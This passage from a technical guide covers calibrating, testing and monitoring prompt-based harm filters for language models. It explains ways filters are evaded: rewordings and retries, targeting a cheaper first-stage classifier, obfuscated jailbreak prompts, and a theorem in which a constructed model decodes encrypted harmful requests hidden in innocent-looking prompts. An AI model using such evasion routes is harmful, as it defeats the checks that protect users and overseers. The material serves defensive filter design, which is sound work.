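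Angelopoulos and colleagues offer partial protection against an attacker who alters prompts. The builder defines a set of changes the attacker might make and uses the worst loss over all of them. For a harm filter, each calibration prompt could come with 25 rewrites, and the builder would count a loss if any version both passed the filter and produced harm. The guarantee then covers an attacker who picks the worst of such rewrites, but not one who makes changes outside the set. Testing the original prompt and its 25 rewrites takes 26 times as many draws.

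### Passing, blocking and checking

A filter can use two thresholds, passing prompts that score below the lower one and blocking those that score above the higher one. For prompts in between, the model writes an answer, and a second classifier checks it before the user sees it. Because the second classifier evaluates the answer itself, it can block a prompt's harmful answers without also blocking its harmless ones.

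Costs determine where the middle band begins and ends. Measure everything in units of one needless refusal, and let a harmful answer cost 500. Suppose the check catches 95% of harmful answers, wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones, and costs 0.3 in computing and delay. The average cost of each option for the three kinds of prompt in the earlier example is then:

| Harm probability | Pass | Block | Generate and check |
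|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 0.60 | 10.3 |

The best policy passes prompts with a harm probability below about 0.0007, blocks those above about 0.027 and checks the answers to those in between. In this middle group, a single threshold of 0.002 refuses 882 harmless answers to stop 18 harmful ones, while checking refuses about 9 harmless answers and lets about 1 harmful one through. Over all 10,000 prompts, replacing the single threshold with this policy lowers the needless-refusal rate from 9.5% to 0.7% and raises the missed-harm share only from 7.2% to 8.6%. If the penalty for each check were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the range for checking would start at 0.00004, and the system would check nearly all traffic.

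The builder can calibrate the system as a whole. A harmful calibration draw counts as missed if its prompt passes unchecked or if the check fails to stop it. The builder raises the lower edge of the band as far as the limit on misses allows. If the check alone misses more than 9 of the 499 harmful draws, no lower edge will satisfy a 2% limit, and the builder has to block more prompts outright or improve the check.

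Cunningham and colleagues tested a related design to reduce computation. A first classifier that uses little compute dismisses prompts that are almost certainly harmless and sends the rest to a second that uses much more. Both read only the prompt. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so total compute depends mainly on how much the first stage uses and what share of harmless prompts it sends on. If the first stage uses 0.1% as much compute as the second and sends on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is about 5.1% of what running the second on every prompt would use. In their tests on requests about biological weapons, the best designs cut compute by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. They suggest that the first stage could also block clearly harmful prompts and send on only the uncertain ones.

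The attack prompts used came from people who had not been trying to beat these particular classifiers. A two-stage system gives attackers an easier target, because a prompt that gets past the first stage never reaches the stronger second stage. The lower edge of a middle band has the same weakness, so the builder should calibrate it with prompts from people who have tried to score below it.

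## Testing the filter and the limits of prompt filtering

After setting the threshold, the builder has to test the filter on prompts that were not used in training or calibration. The test should include prompts the filter would block, because otherwise a filter that refuses half of all harmless requests could look excellent.

### A test procedure

1. Collect fresh prompts that resemble expected traffic, and remove near-copies of training prompts.
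2. Score each prompt, then take one draw from every prompt, including those the filter would block, at the product's own settings.
3. Choose a random subset before seeing any results, and take 20 draws from each prompt in it.
4. Have people read the answers the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.
5. Report the missed-harm share, the needless-refusal rate, and the rate of harm for each harm type and score band.

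The single draws give the most precise averages, and the repeated draws expose score bands that mix risky prompts with safe ones.

Breaking results down by harm type can reveal errors that cancel in the total. Suppose 10,000 prompts score about 0.001 and 11 of their draws are harmful, close to the expected 10. If 8 of those 11 come from the 500 malware prompts among them, the filter underestimates the risk of malware prompts by a factor of 16 and overestimates the risk of the rest.

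Testing ten harm types in each of four score bands makes 40 comparisons, and about two will fall outside their 95% intervals by chance. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons account for this. When *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied one to a published ranking of nine language models, it found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models could be due to chance.

A band with no harmful draws may also prove little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much 520 harmless results should change the odds of a given harm rate against half that rate. The odds of 1% against 0.5% fall to about a fourteenth of what they were, but the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% fall by only 23%.

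### Why 20 draws from one prompt are not 20 cases

Suppose the filter passes 100 of the prompts with repeated draws, and 40 of their 2,000 draws are harmful, a rate of 2%. If the builder treats the draws as independent, the standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000) = 0.0031,

and the 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 2.6%. But suppose all 40 harmful draws came from four prompts, ten from each. The test has only 100 independent observations, one per prompt: four with a harm rate of 0.5 and 96 with a rate of 0. Their standard deviation is 0.098, so the standard error of the average is 0.098/√100 = 0.0098, and the interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.9%. An operator with a limit of 3% would wrongly conclude from the first interval that the filter had met it.

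The earlier formula for a judge's repeated mistakes gives the same result. The correlation between two draws from one prompt is about 0.47 here, so the variance is 9.9 times what it would be for independent draws, and the 2,000 draws are equivalent to about 200 independent ones.

Correlations this large or somewhat smaller are common. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers were only as informative as 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, treated 8,830 answers to 350 prompts as independent and acknowledges that its intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow as a result.

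Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the answers to each question, then computing the standard error from those averages. Another option, which Chandrahas's software uses, is to resample whole prompts many times, each with all its draws, and see how much the result varies.

Both methods need enough groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 as the usual minimum, and in simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, even grouped intervals missed the true value too often when samples were small. When harm is rare, even 100 prompts may be too few. Only four in the example yielded any harm, and the exact interval for that share is 1.1% to 9.9%. If such prompts yield harm in half their draws, the overall rate could be from 0.55% to 5%.

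Resampling can also be unreliable when the test set is small. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 test items. Some resamples contained almost no harmful answers, and the p-value for one effect rose from 0.025 to 0.18. The researchers kept 0.025 as their main figure, but someone building a filter would be safer using the less favourable result.

Related prompts belong in one group as well. *SameFact* (2026), a safety benchmark, repeats its analysis treating all items built from one template as a single group. For a filter, 25 rewrites of one request should count as one group, and so should one user's repeated attempts at the same thing.

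### How a tested filter fails in use

A filter that passes its test can still fail later, and each kind of failure leaves different evidence.

| Cause | What the builder sees |
|---|---|
| New model version or temperature | The same prompts keep their scores, but the rate of harm in each score band changes |
| Rewording | The filter passes some versions of a request and blocks others |
| Retries | Harm per user is much higher than harm per draw |
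| No answers to blocked prompts | New training data contain almost no high-scoring prompts |

Changing the model or the temperature changes p(x). Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make test results less noisy, because that can change what the test measures. In his simplest case, the answer is one of two tokens, and at temperature zero the model always picks the more likely one. A harm probability of 0.4 then becomes 0, and one of 0.6 becomes 1.

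The builder can detect such changes by rerunning a fixed set of prompts at each release and comparing the results prompt by prompt. If the results for the two versions have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this paired comparison halves the variance of the estimated difference compared with using separate prompts. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.) A change in traffic instead shifts how many prompts fall in each band and often leaves the rate within a band unchanged. Either change breaks exchangeability, so the builder has to recalibrate the threshold.

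**Rewording.** If a filter passes 30% of the rewordings of a request, someone who tries five has an 83% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the decisions are independent. Passing some rewordings and blocking others isn't always a mistake, since ordinary rewrites can change p(x), the probability that a prompt yields harm, by orders of magnitude. The builder can check by sampling answers to the rewordings that passed. If those rewordings rarely yield harm, the filter was right to pass them.

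Suppose 1% of users send the same prompt 100 times and the rest send it once. That 1% will receive about half of all the harmful answers, but a test that counts each user once gives them only 1% of the weight. The builder should also estimate harm per user, using real logs to see how often people retry a prompt.

### Getting labels for blocked prompts

When the filter blocks a prompt, the target model writes no response for the judge to label. The builder therefore can't tell how many refusals were needless, or calculate the missed-harm share, which requires knowing how much harm the filter prevented.

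Retraining on the logs makes the problem worse. Suppose that among 1,000 requests about malware, 300 have a harm probability of 0.1 and 700 have one of 0.0005, and the filter blocks the 300. Only the other 700 are then labeled in the logs, so the logged harm rate for malware is 0.05%, while the rate for all 1,000 requests is 3%. The logged labels are correct, but they include no examples of the riskier requests. If a new filter learns a single rate for the topic from them, it will start passing prompts that the old filter rightly blocked.

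To fix this, the builder runs the target model offline on a random sample of blocked prompts, using the same settings and system prompt, and has the judge label each answer. The answers never reach the user. At a sampling rate of 5%, each sampled prompt counts as 20 blocked prompts.

Suppose a filter sees a million prompts in a week and blocks 10,000. The builder samples 500 of the blocked prompts and finds 60 harmful answers, which implies about 1,200 harmful answers prevented and 8,800 needless refusals. A 1% sample of the 990,000 passed prompts contains 5 harmful answers, which implies about 500 in total. The missed-harm share is 500/1,700, or 29%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five answers. Even without counting the sampling error for blocked prompts, the exact confidence interval for those five puts the share between 12% and 49%, so the builder should sample more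 passed prompts next.

The builder can sample prompts near the threshold more heavily than those far above it, for example at 20% and 2%, and weight them by 5 and 50 respectively. No group should have a sampling rate of zero, because weighting can't correct for prompts that could never be selected.

Offline answers don't show what the user would have asked next, and sampling them from an agent that can run code or send messages requires an isolated copy of its tools. For the most dangerous topics, the sampling itself creates harmful text. The system could delete each answer as soon as the judge has labelled it, but then people could no longer check the judge's verdict.

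### A theorem about filters much faster than the model

Better testing can't remove every weakness. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that some language models have harmful prompts that a filter much faster than the model cannot tell apart from innocent ones. The theorem concerns filters that let innocent prompts through, since a filter could still stop the harm by blocking everything.

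The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a long series of steps, however many computers the solver uses. In the standard example, the solver starts with a number r, squares it t times, and keeps only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut.

For example, take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, which is 7 × 11. Ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴. Anyone who knows the primes can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications even if t is a billion. Nobody has proved that solvers who don't know the primes lack a shortcut, but decades of cryptographic experience support the assumption.

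The argument then goes as follows:

1. A program that writes innocent prompts makes its choices with random bits. Ball and colleagues design a version whose bits a reader can work out from the finished prompt.
2. An attacker replaces the random bits with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. To anyone without time to solve the puzzle, both look like random bits, so the prompt looks like any other innocent prompt.
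3. A specially constructed model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If it finds no hidden request, it answers normally.
4. A fast filter that could recognise these prompts could also tell puzzles from random bits, which the assumption rules out.

The theorem does not determine the rate of harm in ordinary traffic. The constructed model behaves like the original on almost all innocent prompts, and an attacker deliberately builds the harmful ones. A filter could miss only 1% of the harm in ordinary traffic and still be unable to stop this attack.

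The theorem also doesn't cover every small filter. If a puzzle takes t steps, the proof rules out filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2, a trillion-step puzzle would rule out only filters that take far fewer than a million steps. A filter that uses a hundredth of its target model's compute may therefore be too large for the proof to apply.

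The constructed model is also artificial, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, replies that an outside filter should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good reply to a regulator who wants one filter for all models, but a weaker one to a builder who knows the target model and can test it.

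They also tested two real filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, on 1,097 prompts written to defeat safety measures. Llama Guard 2 passed 34% of them and ShieldGemma passed 79%. Disguising the text so that a reader had to decode it raised these figures to as much as 88% and 92%. This is good evidence that the two filters are easy to fool, but weaker evidence that the theorem explains why. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, which makes it larger than two of the three models it was protecting, so a shortage of compute relative to those two models can't be the main reason it failed in those cases.

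Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as true of any safety system with less compute than its model, but the theorem establishes only that some models have this weakness. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the barriers to filtering in a broader argument against general guarantees, but allows that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Filtering ordinary traffic to one known model is one such narrow problem.

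### Evidence that harm levels off above zero

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested for a similar limit experimentally. Their filters query the model up to q times for each prompt and return the answer that looks least risky. They report that harm falls as q grows, then levels off above zero. The table shows the share of answers counted as harmful with their simplest filter.

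| Model | q = 1 | q = 16 | q = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Harm was still falling at the largest budget for all nine combinations of model and filter in the published results, so the figures don't establish a floor. For the largest model in the table, fourfold increases in q up to 16 cut harm by an average of 29% each, and the increase from 16 to 64 cut it by 25%. The smallest model's improvement slowed more, from 18% to 7%.

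The measurements are also noisy. With q = 1 a filter has only one answer to choose from, so the choice of filter shouldn't affect the rates, but they differ by up to 3 percentage points between filters for a single model. The drops from q = 16 to q = 64 are no larger, at 2 or 3 points. The paper doesn't report the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate how much of this is chance.

The definition of harm is a more basic problem. A keyword rule labels an answer harmful if it contains signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions or hacking terms. Many of the prompts ask educational questions about cybersecurity, so a harmless lesson could be labeled harmful however often the filter resamples. If a prompt yields harm in 90% of draws and the filter always picks a harmless answer when it has one, harm should fall to 0.9^64, or about 0.1%, after 64 draws. Rates of 9% to 26% therefore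 suggest that the filter's risk score is often wrong, or that some prompts almost always trigger the keyword rule. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human labels and that their figures are not definitive lower bounds.

Their theory doesn't predict a lasting minimum level of harm either. One of its lower bounds is proportional to d/m, where m is the number of queries and d measures the complexity of the harmful behaviour, so the bound shrinks towards zero as m grows. The theory also applies only to filters that must return one of the model's answers. A prompt filter can refuse, and one that refuses everything lets no harm through. The experiment shows that choosing among answers with crude rules leaves a lot of apparent harm, but it doesn't measure a limit on prompt filters.

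### Checks on the answer and inside the model

The theorem is a good reason not to rely on the prompt alone. A harmful request hidden in an innocent-looking prompt may still produce an answer that is easy to recognise as harmful. Ball and colleagues' second theorem is about filters that read the answer, but it concerns harm that is itself too hard to detect. They note that output filters are trivial to build when answers are easy to judge. Printed song lyrics are easy to judge, while a business plan that excludes certain customers without saying so is harder.

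Like a second judge, a second layer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a prompt filter misses 10% of harmful draws and an answer check misses 5%, both miss 0.5% of them when their errors are independent and 2.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.3. Ball and colleagues used the same classifier for prompts and answers. Llama Guard passed the answers to 59% to 67% of the hostile prompts that had got past it, although some of those answers may have been harmless.

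Another option is a filter that reads the target model's internal state. The theorem doesn't cover it, because the filters in the proof have no access to the model's internals. If the model decodes a hidden request, traces of the decoded text may appear in its activations, so the filter doesn't have to decode the request itself. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to internals as well as compute comparable to the model's. But the failure of external filters doesn't prove that internal ones work, and activation classifiers can miss the same harms the model misses. The check also has to continue as the model writes, because a model that decodes the request while it reasons may show nothing unusual before its first token.

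### Training the model to give clearer answers

A developer who controls the target model can also make the filter's job easier. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, first posted in October 2025, propose a method called boundary guidance for a model whose answers pass through a classifier. Developers often train a model to avoid having its answers blocked, which can push the answers to just below the classifier's threshold, where its verdicts are least reliable. Boundary guidance instead rewards answers that the classifier finds clearly safe or clearly unsafe. The reward for an answer is

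helpfulness + |score − 0.5|,

where the score is the classifier's probability that the answer is unsafe and 0.5 is the threshold. The reasoning is that at the best threshold, showing an answer and blocking it are equally good. As the score falls, showing becomes the better choice, and as it rises, blocking does. The system therefore does worst at the threshold itself.

Ball and Haupt trained four small models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks and most of the rest ordinary instructions. Llama Guard 2 was the classifier, and GPT-4.1 rated the system's responses for harmfulness and helpfulness.

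| Model | Harmfulness, before → after | Change in helpfulness | Clear scores on jailbreaks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.27 → 0.17 | +0.13 | 80% → 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.19 → 0.04 | +0.03 | 87% → 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 → 0.04 | +0.03 | 93% → 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.14 → 0.03 | −0.05 | 92% → 100% |

"Clear" means a score below 0.1 or above 0.9. The changes in helpfulness for the 7B and 14B Qwen models could be chance.

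The results depend on the details of the reward. Without the helpfulness term, the three larger models still improved overall, but the smallest learned to refuse nearly everything. Another version rewarded more blatantly unsafe answers when the prompt looked unsafe, so that the classifier would catch them more easily. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models because the classifier missed some of these answers. With a weaker classifier, ShieldGemma, harmfulness fell, but average helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10.

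Ball and Haupt point out that the method can also reward a model for answers that the classifier confidently misjudges. GPT-4.1's ratings are a partial check on this, since that model played no part in training. Training answers had at most 96 tokens, so the results may not carry over to long answers. Ball and Haupt also leave open what happens if the developer later replaces the classifier.

Boundary guidance mainly helps filters that check the answer, and its benefit for a prompt filter is less certain. A model could clearly refuse a prompt in half its draws and give clearly harmful help in the other half. Every answer would then be easy to classify, but p(x) would still be 0.5.

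Another approach is to lower p(x) directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalises a bad answer only when the model produces it during training. If an answer has a probability of one in 10,000, 1,000 draws will miss it about 90% of the time, so training has little direct effect on it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find these rare bad answers, then reduce their probability in the original model.

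A small experiment limited a model's output to two tokens so that the exact probability of a listed swear word could be calculated. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then stalled. The new method kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. The setup, with one prompt and two-token answers, was much simpler than a deployed assistant, but it addresses the rare harm that is hardest to predict with a prompt filter.

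Both methods change the target model, so the old outcome labels no longer describe it. The builder has to sample new answers from the changed model, recalibrate the threshold and run the test again.
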